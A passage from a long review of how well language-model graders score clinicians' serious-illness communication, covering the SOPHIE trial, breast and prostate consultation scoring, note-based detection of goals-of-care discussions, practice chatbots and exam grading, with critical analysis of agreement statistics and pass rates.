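However, the groups finished almost level. The SOPHIE group gained more mainly because it started lower, and a group that starts low by chance tends to rise somewhat on a second test anyway. The team checked this for Empower, where the starting gap was widest, by leaving out the participants at the extremes, and the SOPHIE group still gained more (0.16 against 0.08). The journal's pre-publication record, *The Effects of Generative AI Virtual Patient in Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), shows that the researchers registered the trial retrospectively, so there is no public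 pre-trial plan to compare with the reported outcomes.

The trial is fairly good evidence that half an hour of practice with feedback beats half an hour of reading, at least on the same day, but it provides little evidence about whether the feedback was accurate. SOPHIE's software used fixed rules and the small language model BERT to tag each of the clinician's statements with a skill. In a sample transcript in the preprint, a participant tells SOPHIE "you have only a few months left I am afraid". The software tags this as Empathize, possibly because of the words "I am afraid", even though the statement is very explicit. Participants nevertheless rated the feedback 4.7 out of 5, higher than any other feature.

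### Ten candidate graders

In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (September 2026), Hasan, Epstein and colleagues used the trial's recordings to test whether a language model could replace the human raters. They transcribed the videos with software and gave each transcript to six OpenAI models, along with the same form and instructions the human raters had used. They ran four of the models at both a low and a high setting for how much the model reasons before answering, which made ten configurations in all. The reference was the average score from the four outside raters and the 13 standardized patients, with the patients counted together as a fifth rater.

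The table gives each setting's correlation with that reference. The error is the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and reasoning setting | Overall correlation | Overall error | Be Explicit correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.774 | 0.108 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.710 | 0.140 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5, low | 0.773 | 0.129 | 0.484 |
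| GPT-5, high | 0.752 | 0.133 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5-mini, low | 0.714 | 0.115 | 0.484 |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 0.761 | 0.154 | 0.477 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.759 | 0.106 | 0.426 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.746 | 0.126 | 0.414 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low | 0.641 | 0.140 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 0.732 | 0.116 | 0.452 |

More reasoning raised the overall correlation of the two small models and slightly lowered that of the two large ones. It reduced the overall error only for GPT-5.4-mini. On Be Explicit, the correlation fell by less than 0.02 in each of the four models, which could be chance.

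Hasan and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 with low reasoning because it had the lowest overall error and did well across the skills overall. The model was the best of the ten on Empower (0.799) and respectable on Empathize (0.670), but second worst on Be Explicit. GPT-4.1, an older model, had a slightly higher overall correlation, almost the same overall error, and a much higher correlation on Be Explicit. Its main weakness was a larger error on Empathize (0.174 against 0.136). A team that cared most about Be Explicit would probably have chosen GPT-4.1.

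### Why Be Explicit matters

All ten settings did worse on Be Explicit than on the other two skills. The chosen grader's correlation of 0.426 means its scores account for about 18% of the variation in the human scores.

This skill can determine whether a patient learns that they are dying. As many as 68% of people with late-stage cancer leave their doctor's office underestimating how serious their illness is, overestimating how long they will live, or both, according to the University of Rochester (2021). Horowitz and colleagues argue that the hedging and euphemism clinicians often use to protect patients leave families confused and exhausted and delay necessary decisions.

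The oncologist might tell the woman with lung cancer, "There's been some progression, so we'll look at what else we can offer." The reply is short and polite and contains little jargon, but she could easily go home believing that the next drug will get her to the wedding and well beyond it. If a grader credits the reply as explicit, the oncologist will probably say the same thing to the next patient. A clinician whom the grader wrongly marks down for vagueness, on the other hand, may become blunter than patients want.

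Hasan and colleagues say the reason for the weak agreement is unknown. One possible cause is that human scores for Be Explicit varied less in the trial than those for the other skills, and correlations tend to be lower when scores vary less.

Bunching can't be the whole explanation, though, because the chosen grader's average error on Be Explicit was also large, at 0.170. The human scores in the trial had a standard deviation of about 0.11, so giving every conversation the average score would have produced an average error of about 0.085. This comparison is rough because the later study put the ratings on a different scale, but even if that scale stretched the scores by half, the error would be only about 0.13.

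The form may be part of the problem. Clinicians earn marks on one item for sharing the prognosis accurately, as weeks or months and less than a year. Horowitz and colleagues say a clinician should fit the amount of detail to what the patient wants to hear. A clinician who respects a patient's request not to be given a time follows their framework but does badly on the item, and raters could reasonably differ on the score. Another item, on jargon, is reverse-scored, so a high mark is bad.

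The result contrasts with PALLM, in which GPT-4 was better at detecting unclear replies than poor responses to emotion. But the unclear replies in those scripts contained obvious jargon or long sentences. A clinician can be unclear without either, for example by never telling the patient that the illness will kill them.

### Comparing the grader with individual raters

A correlation of 0.759 is hard to judge without knowing how well the human raters would do on the same test, so Hasan and colleagues made a leave-one-rater-out comparison. They compared each human source's scores with the average of the other four. They also report the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

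| Who is compared | With the average of | Correlation | ICC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | All five human sources | 0.759 | 0.746 (0.640 to 0.830) |
| Grader | The four outside raters | 0.719 | 0.702 (0.570 to 0.800) |
| Standardized patients | The four outside raters | 0.680 | 0.633 (0.490 to 0.740) |
| Outside rater A | The other four sources | 0.806 | 0.780 (0.680 to 0.850) |
| Outside rater B | The other four sources | 0.625 | 0.596 (0.430 to 0.720) |
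| Outside rater C | The other four sources | 0.825 | 0.744 (0.620 to 0.830) |
| Outside rater D | The other four sources | 0.642 | 0.638 (0.500 to 0.740) |

The grader ranks third of the six by correlation and second by ICC. It worked from transcripts alone, while the human raters could see and hear the speakers. Hasan and colleagues conclude that it performed in the upper part of the human raters' range.

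The comparison slightly favors the grader. Its reference averages five sources, while each person's averages only four, and an average of five is less noisy, so it is easier to match. Given how well these raters agreed with each other, the extra source should add only about 0.01 to a correlation. The second and third rows of the table avoid the problem by comparing the grader and the standardized patients with the same four raters. The grader does better there too, though the intervals overlap a good deal.

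*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to make the whole comparison like that. The procedure leaves out one human rater at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters. A statistical test then determines whether the model does at least as well as the rater, after a small allowance for the extra cost of human rating. If the model passes against at least half of the raters, the researcher can justify using it in their place. The procedure needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The SOPHIE archive is large enough, with five sources and 102 conversations.

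Choosing and assessing the grader on the same conversations makes its results look better than they would on new ones. This probably affects the correlation only a little, since three other settings had higher correlations. It matters more for the error, because the grader was chosen partly for its low error. Its error was 0.106, only slightly below the lowest errors among the other nine settings (0.108 to 0.154) and the human sources (0.111 to 0.155).

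Two limits on the claim of human-level agreement are more serious. The comparison with individual raters covers only the overall score, so it cannot show whether people also disagreed about Be Explicit. The human raters were actors with training or experience in teaching these skills, not palliative care clinicians, and a specialist might have scored the same conversations differently.

### What rescaling hides

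Before comparing anything, Hasan and colleagues rescaled each human rater's scores so that the rater's lowest became 0 and highest became 1:

Rescaled score = (score − rater's lowest score) / (rater's highest score − rater's lowest score)

They did this to remove differences in how raters use the scale. That is sensible for studying whether raters rank conversations similarly, but it discards the information an examiner needs most.

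Suppose a strict rater scores four conversations 40, 50, 60 and 70, and a lenient rater scores the same four 60, 70, 80 and 90. With a pass mark of 65, the strict rater passes one clinician and the lenient rater passes three. After rescaling, both sets become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The two raters now agree perfectly, even on the absolute-agreement ICC, because rescaling has removed the difference in strictness that this form of the ICC is designed to detect.

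The high ICC in the SOPHIE study therefore does not show that the grader is as strict as a person. The methods section describes rescaling the human ratings but does not mention rescaling the grader's. If the researchers rescaled both, they removed most of any difference in strictness. If they rescaled only the human ratings, they compared the grader's scores with scores on a scale that no human rater had used. Either way, we would not know whether a pass mark set by people would fall in the same place on the grader's scale.

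The rubric also has no pass mark. Haut and colleagues designed it to measure improvement within one person and say that it does not define an ideal level of performance. Measuring improvement may be enough for coaching, but a medical school that wanted to fail students on these scores would first have to set a standard and then check the grader against it using the original marks. Such tools can be too lenient. Zhang's (2026) review of AI-simulated patients used for assessment found that some studies reported moderate to strong agreement with human ratings, while others reported inflated scores.

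### How many poor conversations would pass

Hasan and colleagues used no pass mark, so they could not calculate false approval or false rejection rates. The correlations allow a rough estimate of these rates under some generous assumptions: the scores follow a bell curve, the human reference would fail the lowest fifth of conversations, and the grader would also fail exactly a fifth.

| Who is grading | Correlation | Inadequate conversations passed | Adequate conversations failed |
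|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen grader, overall score | 0.759 | 39% | 10% |
| Average human source, overall score | 0.716 | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1, Be Explicit | 0.598 | 51% | 13% |
| Chosen grader, Be Explicit | 0.426 | 61% | 15% |

A grader that failed a fifth of conversations at random would pass 80% of the inadequate ones. On the overall score, the chosen grader does much better than that and about as well as a single human rater. But on these assumptions, a single rater would still pass about two in five of the conversations that the group judged inadequate, so matching one rater is a low standard for an examination. On Be Explicit, the chosen grader would pass roughly three in five of the inadequate conversations.

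### The grader on new participants

Hasan and colleagues then used the grader to score a new version of the system, SOPHIE 2.0, which runs in a web browser and needs no staff. It offers 24 scenarios in fields from cardiology to dentistry. Between February and July 2026, 91 people filled in the first survey and 59 finished the study, most of them practising clinicians. Each chose a scenario, talked with a simulated patient for three to ten minutes, received feedback, and then did it again.

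The average overall score rose from 0.403 in the first session to 0.471 in the second, a gain of 0.068 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.098). There was no control group, and the researchers say they cannot attribute the gain to the training. Participants may have got used to the system or picked an easier scenario the second time. In the earlier trial, the group that only read a paper gained 0.06 between its two conversations. The scales may differ, but this suggests that participants would have improved about as much without practicing on SOPHIE.

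Scores rose by 0.107 for Empathize and 0.083 for Empower. The gain for Be Explicit was 0.014, which could be due to chance. In the earlier trial, where people did the rating, the SOPHIE group improved by 0.13 on that skill. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the new participants may not have become more explicit, or that the grader may have missed their improvement. The second possibility would be unsurprising, since the grader agreed only weakly with human raters on this skill.

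They also report that the 16 participants with earlier communication training scored higher than the 43 without it (0.468 against 0.426), and take this as further evidence that the grader detects real differences. This is weak evidence, because people with training have also learned the phrases that such courses teach, and a grader that rewarded only those phrases would produce the same gap.

No person rated the new conversations, which differed from those used to validate the grader. The validation covered three cases of advanced cancer played by human actors, while the new participants talked to software about many other problems. *"Crash Test Dummies" for AI-Enabled Clinical Assessment* (2026) makes the related criticism that most evaluations in the field check whether the AI agrees with human raters but cannot measure how cases, learners and raters together shape a score. The new participants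 averaged 0.403 in their first session, well below the starting averages of 0.52 and 0.59 for the two groups in the earlier trial, even though the new group had a larger share of practising clinicians. They may have communicated worse, the scenarios may have been harder, or the grader may be stricter than the actors were.

Hasan and colleagues call for tests on independent groups and for a study of where the grader succeeds and fails before anyone deploys it more widely. They also say future work should examine whether clinicians retain the skills and use them with real patients.

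## Recorded cancer consultations and clinical notes

Real consultations are harder to grade than PALLM's scripts or SOPHIE's simulated consultations because they are longer, move between topics, and were not designed to display any skill. Researchers have tested graders on two sets of recorded cancer visits, one about surgery for early breast cancer and one about prostate cancer that had not spread, but neither set covers palliative care. Other teams have used models to read the notes that clinicians write after serious-illness conversations, though these notes give only a second-hand account of what was said.

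### Shared decisions about breast surgery

In shared decision-making, the clinician and patient compare the options together and choose one that fits what the patient wants. Outside raters can use a five-item scale, Observer OPTION-5, to score how far a clinician does this. In *Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making*, Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues tested six models on the scale, using 287 transcripts from a trial at four cancer centres in which 12 surgeons talked with women about mastectomy and breast-conserving surgery. Two trained raters had listened to each recording and scored every item from 0 to 4, and the item scores convert to a total from 0 to 100.

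The table gives the correlation between the two raters, then each leading model's correlation with the raters' average.

| Item | What the clinician does | Two raters | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision awareness | Makes clear that there is a choice | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Team talk | Offers to help the patient get informed and weigh the options | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Option talk | Explains the options and helps compare them | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
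| Preference elicitation | Asks what the patient prefers | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Decision talk | Works those preferences into the decision | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Total score | | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The other four models' totals correlated with the human scores at between 0.20 and 0.40.

Because models did worse on long inputs, the researchers cut the transcripts, which averaged 488 lines, into blocks of 120 lines. In each block, the model picked out the lines that showed an item, scored them and explained why. The visit's score for an item was the average of the non-zero scores, or 0 if there were none. Under this rule, a surgeon who asks about preferences once, and well, is not marked down for spending the rest of the visit on other matters. But one mistaken non-zero score is enough to raise an item above 0.

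The researchers chose the prompt by trying several on 40 visits with GPT-4o. When they gave it only the definitions and asked about one item at a time, the correlation was 0.22, because the model credited remarks that belonged to the other four items. Asking about all five together raised it to 0.46, and adding detailed descriptions with examples of each score raised it to 0.50. They also tried adding a sixth category for good communication that the scale doesn't cover, such as greeting the patient. The model then gave credit wrongly less often, but it also put examples of the five items into the new category, and the correlation fell to 0.32.

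On the remaining 247 visits, GPT-4o's scores had the 0.64 correlation shown in the table with the average of two raters' scores. The two raters correlated at 0.77, so by the Spearman–Brown formula their average has a reliability of about 0.87. A perfect grader would correlate with that average at about 0.93, the square root of its reliability. GPT-4o reached 69% of this maximum and Gemini 63%, both below the 70% that Selvaraj and colleagues had set as the mark of strong performance. They treat 0.77 as the highest correlation any model could achieve, which puts GPT-4o at 83% of the maximum, but this is too generous because the average is more reliable than either rater alone.

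The two raters agreed best on option talk, but GPT-4o reached only 0.31 on it, so disagreement between raters doesn't explain the weakest results. Surgeons may explain options at several points in a visit, so splitting the transcript into blocks could have lowered the result for this item most, but the study did not test that.

### High scores, low scores and the visits in between

Selvaraj and colleagues also split the visits at 50 points, the middle of the scale, and used a t-test to compare the model's average scores for the two groups. The high group's average was clearly higher (t = 10.05 for GPT-4o). But with 247 visits, the averages can differ by more than chance would produce even if the model's scores would put many individual visits in the wrong group.

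If the two groups are about equal in size and the scores in each follow a bell curve, the t value implies that their averages are roughly 1.3 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between the averages would then put about one visit in four in the wrong group.

Human raters scored about two-thirds of these visits at least 25 points from the dividing line, with 30% at 25 or below and 35% at 75 or above. The model's mistakes probably cluster in the remaining third. At a correlation of 0.64, human scores vary around the model's best prediction with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so raters could easily give a 35 or a 65 to a visit that the model places at 50. Some borderline visits may have no settled answer, since the two raters differed by more than 10 points on 158 of the 247 visits.

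GPT-4o was also lenient, scoring each item 0.25 points above the raters on average, or about 6 points on the total. The two raters differed from each other by 2.5 points on average. With a 6-point bias, a visit that human raters scored at 45 would score 51 and pass. The bias grew at higher scores, so it may be smaller near the pass mark, but GPT-4o would still tend to pass some visits there that human raters would fail.

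The models did better at ranking surgeons, whose scores are averages over many visits. The correlation rose to 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Gemini, but with only 12 surgeons, even the 0.88 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.6 to 0.97. On this evidence, a hospital could more reasonably use such a grader to track a department over a year than to assess a surgeon's performance in a single visit.

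### Numbers in prostate consultations

Lopez-Garcia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Physician Risk Communication in Prostate Cancer Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a narrower task: scoring how precisely physicians described five topics in transcripts of 20 visits with newly diagnosed men. The topics were the cancer's prognosis, the man's life expectancy apart from the cancer, and the risks of erectile dysfunction, incontinence and irritative urinary symptoms.

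Each passage consisted of one key sentence with the three sentences before and after it, and received a score from 0 to 5. For cancer prognosis, the best prompt took the model through the scale as a series of questions:

1. Does the passage mention the risk of dying of the cancer or of its spread? If not, the score is 0.
2. Does the physician describe the risk? A bare mention scores 1 and a description in words, such as "low risk", scores 2. A number moves the passage to the next question.
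3. Does the physician compare the risk with and without treatment? If not, the score is 3.
4. Is the risk given for the patient's own projected life expectancy? The score is 4 if not and 5 if so.

In one passage, a physician says the risk of dying of a cancer like this over 25 years is 15 to 20 percent, and treatment lowers it to 5 to 10 percent. The passage scores a 4 because the physician does not relate the 25 years to the man's life expectancy.

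The researchers report micro-averaged F1, which pools all six scores. Since every passage gets only one score, this equals the percentage of passages scored exactly right. The second column below is an estimate, explained after the table.

| Topic | Agreement between two annotators | One annotator against the final scores (estimate) | GPT-4o, rubric only | GPT-4o, steps and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
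| Cancer prognosis | 85% | 93% | 58% | 92% |
| Life expectancy | 83% | 92% | 72% | 87% |
| Erectile dysfunction | 84% | 92% | 60% | 85% |
| Incontinence | 85% | 92% | 63% | 85% |
| Irritative symptoms | 87% | 94% | 78% | 92% |

The steps and examples helped a great deal. Lopez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the resulting scores match the agreement between annotators, but the annotators were compared with each other before they discussed their disagreements, while the model was compared with the scores they settled on afterwards. If each discussion ended with one of the two original scores, an average annotator matched the final scores on every passage the two had agreed on and on half of the others, which gives the 92% to 94% in the table. By this standard, GPT-4o was about level with a person on cancer prognosis and irritative symptoms and 5 to 7 points behind on the other topics. With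 only 50 or 60 test passages per topic, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

The result for irritative symptoms is also less impressive than it looks. Physicians did not mention these symptoms in 65% of the passages, so a grader that always answered 0 would have been right 65% of the time.

The published error charts show that the model made about 35 mistakes in 290 passages, scoring roughly 20 too low and 14 too high. It often gave a 0 when a physician talked about "nerve-sparing" surgery without naming erectile dysfunction. On life expectancy, however, six of its eight wrong scores were too high. In three cases, the physician had given a rough number of years and mentioned the man's age, and the model treated this as a personal estimate.

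The task was easier than grading a whole visit because earlier software, described in *Development and validation of a natural language processing system*, had picked out the sentences most likely to be relevant, and people had removed the irrelevant ones. In routine use, a physician could get a low score because the software missed the one sentence in which they gave the number.

It was also easier than judging how someone delivers bad news. A grader can check the physician's words for a percentage and the period it covers. Suppose an oncologist tells the woman with the June wedding, "Without treatment, 80% of people in your position die within a year, and with it 65% do." On the prostate rubric for prognosis, that scores at least a 4, while "I'm worried that you may not be alive in June" scores a 2. The rubric makes sense for men choosing between treatments with similar survival and different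 side effects, many of whom want figures. But it doesn't score whether the patient wanted to know her prognosis, or whether the physician stopped talking once she had heard it.

### What a transcript leaves out

As of December 2026, no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a language model's grades of recorded palliative care conversations with experts' grades. The University of Virginia team behind PALLM has recorded such conversations but has not published detailed results. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a scoping review, mostly describes systems that find these conversations in medical records or extract patients' goals from them.

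Some studies come close to automated grading of clinicians. *Medicaid Risk Contracts In The New ACO LEAD Model*, a bulletin from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes models that combined transcripts with pitch, energy and pauses from the audio. The best model correctly predicted about two-thirds of the time whether patients would accept palliative care, but it did not grade the clinicians. In *Empathy from Clinicians in the Neurocritical Care Unit*, researchers analysed clinicians' empathy in 30 recorded family meetings without using a model.

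*Somtimes*, a paper on sorting conversations by how they unfold, uses human-transcribed consultations between 54 palliative care clinicians and 231 hospitalized people with advanced cancer. The 171 conversations that lasted more than 15 minutes averaged 36 minutes and about 4,700 words. To test a grader on these consultations, researchers would also need expert ratings of how well the clinicians communicated.

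They would also have to decide what to give the grader. SOPHIE's grader and both of the cancer graders above worked from transcripts alone, and ordinary transcripts don't record silence. *Silence in Conversations About Advancing Pediatric Cancer* describes an oncologist asking a parent who should tell the child the news. The parent replies, "Well, you decide amongst yourselves," and five seconds of silence follow. After more questions, the parent says that the doctors can tell her, and seven more seconds of silence follow. The oncologist says, "I'm very sorry," and nobody speaks for 22 seconds. Without the timings, a transcript would show only three words of sympathy, and a grader could reasonably mark the response as inadequate.

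*Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a systematic review, describes a program that searched audio for "connectional silence", a pause in which doctor and patient seem to share a moment. The program found all 41 such silences in 100 minutes of conversation. But it only flagged possible pauses, and a person then listened to the ten seconds before and the five seconds after to decide whether the silence was one of connection or had another cause, such as the doctor looking something up. Only 587 of 1,000 flagged clips contained a real pause of any kind.

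Tone is harder to restore, because "What are you hoping for?" reads the same whether the clinician asked it kindly or impatiently. A transcript may not show that the patient was crying unless the transcriber wrote it down. Interruptions can also be lost, because transcripts usually put overlapping speech in consecutive turns, so a clinician who talked over a crying patient may appear to have waited for her to finish.

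How much this changes a grade probably depends on the skill. *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts* compared scores from video with scores from transcripts for 40 encounters between students and child patients. On the 15 points that did not concern nonverbal behaviour, the average score was 8.93 from either source, with an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.834. Using transcripts therefore neither raised nor lower​ed scores overall, though some individual scores changed. Part of that change may be the ordinary variation between two ratings of the same encounter. The video form had five more points for nonverbal behaviour, which can't be scored from a transcript. Nonverbal behaviour might deserve a larger share of the grade in a conversation about dying.

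### Finding the conversation in the notes

Hospitals have far more notes than recordings. The simplest use of a model is to check whether a note records a goals-of-care discussion, in which clinicians and patients talk about what treatment should achieve. Finding these discussions by hand is slow. They made up less than 1% of the text in the hospital records used for *Assessment of a zero-shot large language model*.

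That study compared Meta's Llama 3.3, used "zero-shot" (with instructions but no training examples), with a version of BERT that the researchers had trained on 4,642 hand-labelled notes. In records from 617 patients, the two did equally well. Llama's area under the curve was 0.979, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen record with a discussion above one without. The F1 score of 0.83 is more informative because most notes contain no discussion. A grader would get that score if it missed one in six real discussions and one in six of the discussions it reported was something else.

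Unger (2026), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a six-month pilot at four hospitals in which a model added notes to a live list of goals-of-care documentation. Each week, the model found about 15 notes that the usual search for a standard phrase would have missed. Reviewers judged more than 80% of these to contain high-quality documentation. They reviewed only notes the model had flagged, so the review does not measure how many discussions the model missed.

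Models do less well when they have to identify what a discussion covered. Agaronnik, Davis and Sounack used a GPT-4o tool to look for six topics from the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2017 communication guidelines in 134 notes. The notes came from 30 patients with advanced cancer at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The model took about seven seconds per note, compared with five to seven minutes for a person. Its sensitivity, or recall, ranged from 0.43 to 1.0 across the topics. Its specificity, the share of notes without the topic that it correctly identified as such, ranged from 0.32 to 0.99.

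At the bottom of those ranges, the model missed 57% of the notes that covered one topic and reported a topic in 68% of the notes that lacked it. If a recorded topic counts as a pass, the second figure is a false pass rate. The researchers also calculated a "hallucination index" for invented content, but they report in their abstract only that the average was low. The model could still have invented content frequently on one topic. Cortese (2026) reports that the society has since updated its guidelines, so the list of topics may need to change.

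*How Patient-Centered Are Advance Care Planning Notes?*, by Kim, Low and colleagues, examines whether a note template leads hospital clinicians to record more of what matters to patients. The rubric has nine yes-or-no items, including whether the note records the patient's goals, fears and valued activities. On 52 test notes, a Qwen model agreed with the consensus of clinician raters on 80% of items, while the raters agreed with that consensus at least 94% of the time. The largest mismatches were on fears, valued activities and the abilities a patient could not bear to lose.

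Nearly all of the model's errors were too lenient. At 80% agreement, it was wrong on about 1.8 of the nine items per note, and its average score was 7.05, compared with 4.97 for the human reviewers. A gap of about two points is possible only if nearly every error credited a missing item. The reviewers found about four items missing from a typical note, so the model credited nearly half of them.

Kim and colleagues then used the model to score 971 notes from before and after the template's introduction. The average rose from 5.05 to 5.28. Notes written with the template averaged 6.42, while narrative notes from the same period stayed at 5.05. The difference is probably real, because the reviewers also scored template notes higher in the test set. However, clinicians chose whether to use the template, and the keener ones may have been more likely to do so. Even the template notes averaged less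 than the 7.05 that the model had given the test set, which mixed both kinds of note. This suggests that the model's scoring had become stricter or that the notes had changed.

### From the conversation to the note

However accurately a grader reads clinical notes, it can only assess what the clinician wrote down. Ma, Schlichte and colleagues (2024), in *Do goals of care documentation reflect the conversation?*, compared 40 transcripts of conversations led by nurses and social workers with the notes about them. The notes completely recorded who would decide for the patient in 93% of cases, but only partly recorded goals and values in 38% and end-of-life planning in 48%. In a third of cases, the patient's understanding of the illness was discussed but missing from the note, and in two cases it was recorded incorrectly. A grader using those notes would fail some clinicians for leaving out topics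 they had discussed.

Some facts that are easy for clinicians to record are harder for a model to extract. *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information* found that a Mistral model did comparatively poorly at identifying the decision maker, possibly because notes often refer to that person indirectly.

Clinical notes rarely record emotion. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Assess Goals-of-Care Conversations for Patients With Cancer*, Greene, Broadwater and colleagues (2025) looked for eight components of a good discussion in the notes of 2,031 patients who had died of cancer. They found family involvement recorded for 75% of patients and fears for 21%. Of patients with seven components recorded, 50% received aggressive care near death, compared with 73% of those with none. More thorough conversations may have led to less aggressive care, but patients who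 declined slowly also had more time for both the conversations and a move to hospice.

A clinical note can show that a topic came up, but not how the clinician handled it. When the woman with lung cancer was afraid, one oncologist answered with response rates, while the other asked about her daughter's wedding and waited. Either could have written afterward, "Reviewed scan and prognosis. Patient hopes to attend daughter's wedding in June. Support provided."

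This matters when hospitals use notes to give clinicians feedback. Dana-Farber's *How AI Is Unlocking Critical Information Hidden in Cancer Patient Records* describes a keyword tool that finds patients with no recorded goals-of-care conversation, so that their oncologists can receive reminders and monthly reports. The institute now uses the tool at all its sites. The reminders may well prompt more conversations, but an oncologist can also satisfy them by writing fuller notes without changing how they talk to patients.

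## Practice tools and student examinations

Learners who practise with a simulated patient can get automated comments on the conversation within seconds of finishing it. Several tools now provide such comments for serious-illness conversations, but their developers have mostly asked learners whether the comments were useful and have not checked them against expert ratings. Researchers have checked automated grades more closely in student examinations, where faculty marks are already available for comparison.

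### Tools for practice

Sehgal, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe a University of Pennsylvania chatbot that uses GPT-4o to play a seriously ill patient, by text or voice, and then to comment on what the clinician said. The researchers instruct it to comment on moments that the clinician could have handled better. It checks whether the clinician met emotional reactions with suitable NURSE statements, and looks for jargon, skipped opening steps and vague delivery of the news. Each comment quotes the clinician and suggests better wording.

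In one example from the prompt, a clinician tells a family member, "This must be really hard. But let's talk about next steps." The prompt suggests pausing after acknowledging the difficulty, then asking what is on the person's mind. It also warns that "I understand" can sound overconfident about what a family is going through. However, another example recommends "I know this must be really hard to hear," which has much the same problem.

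The prompt has categories only for faults and no way to report that a conversation needed no changes, so even a skilled clinician will probably get a list of corrections. This makes false rejections likely. Some participants asked for more praise, and a few experienced physicians found the comments patronizing or too prescriptive.

Seventeen US clinicians and trainees tried PAL, including seven attending physicians. On average, they rated the usefulness of its feedback 4.1 out of 5 and its value for learning skills 4.0. Hosting and model use cost $32.59 for the whole study, whereas the researchers' institution pays about $7,000 to train about 15 clinicians with standardized patients. Two of the physicians worked in palliative care, but Sehgal and colleagues do not report that these two or any other experts checked PAL's comments.

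Kishikawa, Morita and Kodera at the University of Tokyo tested a similar tool in Japanese in *Large language model–based simulated patient training for heart failure palliative care communication* (2026). GPT-4o-mini plays a patient with advanced heart failure and then comments on the physician's replies using two frameworks, NURSE and SHARE. SHARE is a Japanese protocol for breaking bad news that covers a supportive environment, how to deliver the news, additional information, and reassurance and emotional support. The article does not include the prompts, so readers cannot tell what the model would count as a supportive environment in a typed chat.

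Eleven physicians took part, seven of them cardiologists. In one session the model began acting as the physician, so the researchers excluded that session. The other ten physicians rated themselves before and after a single short session. Their average rating of their own knowledge of palliative care communication rose from 2.3 to 4.0 out of 5, and their confidence in using it with heart-failure patients rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Their rating of how well they respond to patients' emotions rose from 3.1 to 3.4, which could easily be due to chance. They rated the feedback 4.4 for appropriateness but wanted it to be more specific. The study had no control group, and Kishikawa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the feedback with expert ratings.

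*EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that simulated patients' emotions change too little during a conversation. The software plays the patient but gives learners no feedback. Before each reply, a second model called the Emotion Director sets how strongly the patient should react and how composed they should be. No people took part in the tests. GPT-4o-mini played the physician, the patient profiles came from hospital records of 20 people with metastatic cancer, and GPT-5-mini graded the patient's emotional realism on five-point scales for shock, fear, emotional breakdown and mixed feelings.

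When GPT-4o-mini also played the patient, adding the Emotion Director raised the average score for shock from 2.45 to 3.70 and for breakdown from 2.00 to 3.52. However, the scales measure how much emotion the patient shows, not how realistic the patient is. A patient who responds to bad news with "Okay. What happens next in terms of treatment?" gets the lowest score for fear, though some real patients respond like that. The Emotion Director's instructions also contain sample lines very similar to those in the grader's rubric. At full intensity the patient says "I'm terrified," and the rubric's example of the highest fear score begins "I'm so terrified." The higher scores may therefore reflect little more than the model following its instructions. Wu and colleagues say palliative care clinicians should check the results next.

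### Satisfaction and accuracy

A learner can like a comment, and feel more confident after reading it, even if an expert would disagree with it. In the trial of SOPHIE by Haut and colleagues, participants who trained with the tool rated their confidence in their communication skills 4.31 out of 5 on average, against 3.83 for those who only read. But Zhang, Daniels and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment* that the software that tagged participants' statements by skill was right only 72% of the time. The trial did have people rate the participants' later conversations, which the PAL and Tokyo studies did not.

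The same gap exists in other fields. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of tools for international dental students, found that studies mostly reported feasibility, usability, satisfaction and confidence. None followed learners from practice with AI to real patients. Greater confidence is welcome if learners' skills have also improved, but otherwise it may make them less likely to ask for help.

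### Faculty marks and model marks

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between stations, each with a short clinical task and often a standardized patient. An examiner at each station fills in a checklist, gives broader ratings, or does both.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, tested DeepSeek-V3 as a grader on 92 fourth-year students at Peking Union Medical College Hospital who were preparing for such an assessment. Each student spoke for up to 15 minutes with a virtual patient who had a fever, diarrhoea or a cough. The model and one of ten faculty members then scored the student separately. Each gave up to 50 points for information gathering, using about 40 checklist items, and up to 50 for communication, using ten broader criteria such as summarizing, moving smoothly between topics and showing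 humanistic care.

| | Information gathering | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| ICC between model and faculty | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Rank correlation | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Unexplained variation in faculty scores due to differences between faculty members | 23% | 52% |

The model agreed less with faculty on communication, but the faculty's scores did little to distinguish students from one another. About half of the students got between 47 and 49 out of 50, and much of the remaining variation arose because some faculty members graded more strictly than others. The faculty had received only a brief introduction to the rubric and had not practised scoring together. Only one faculty member rated each student, so the study cannot show how closely two faculty members would have agreed.

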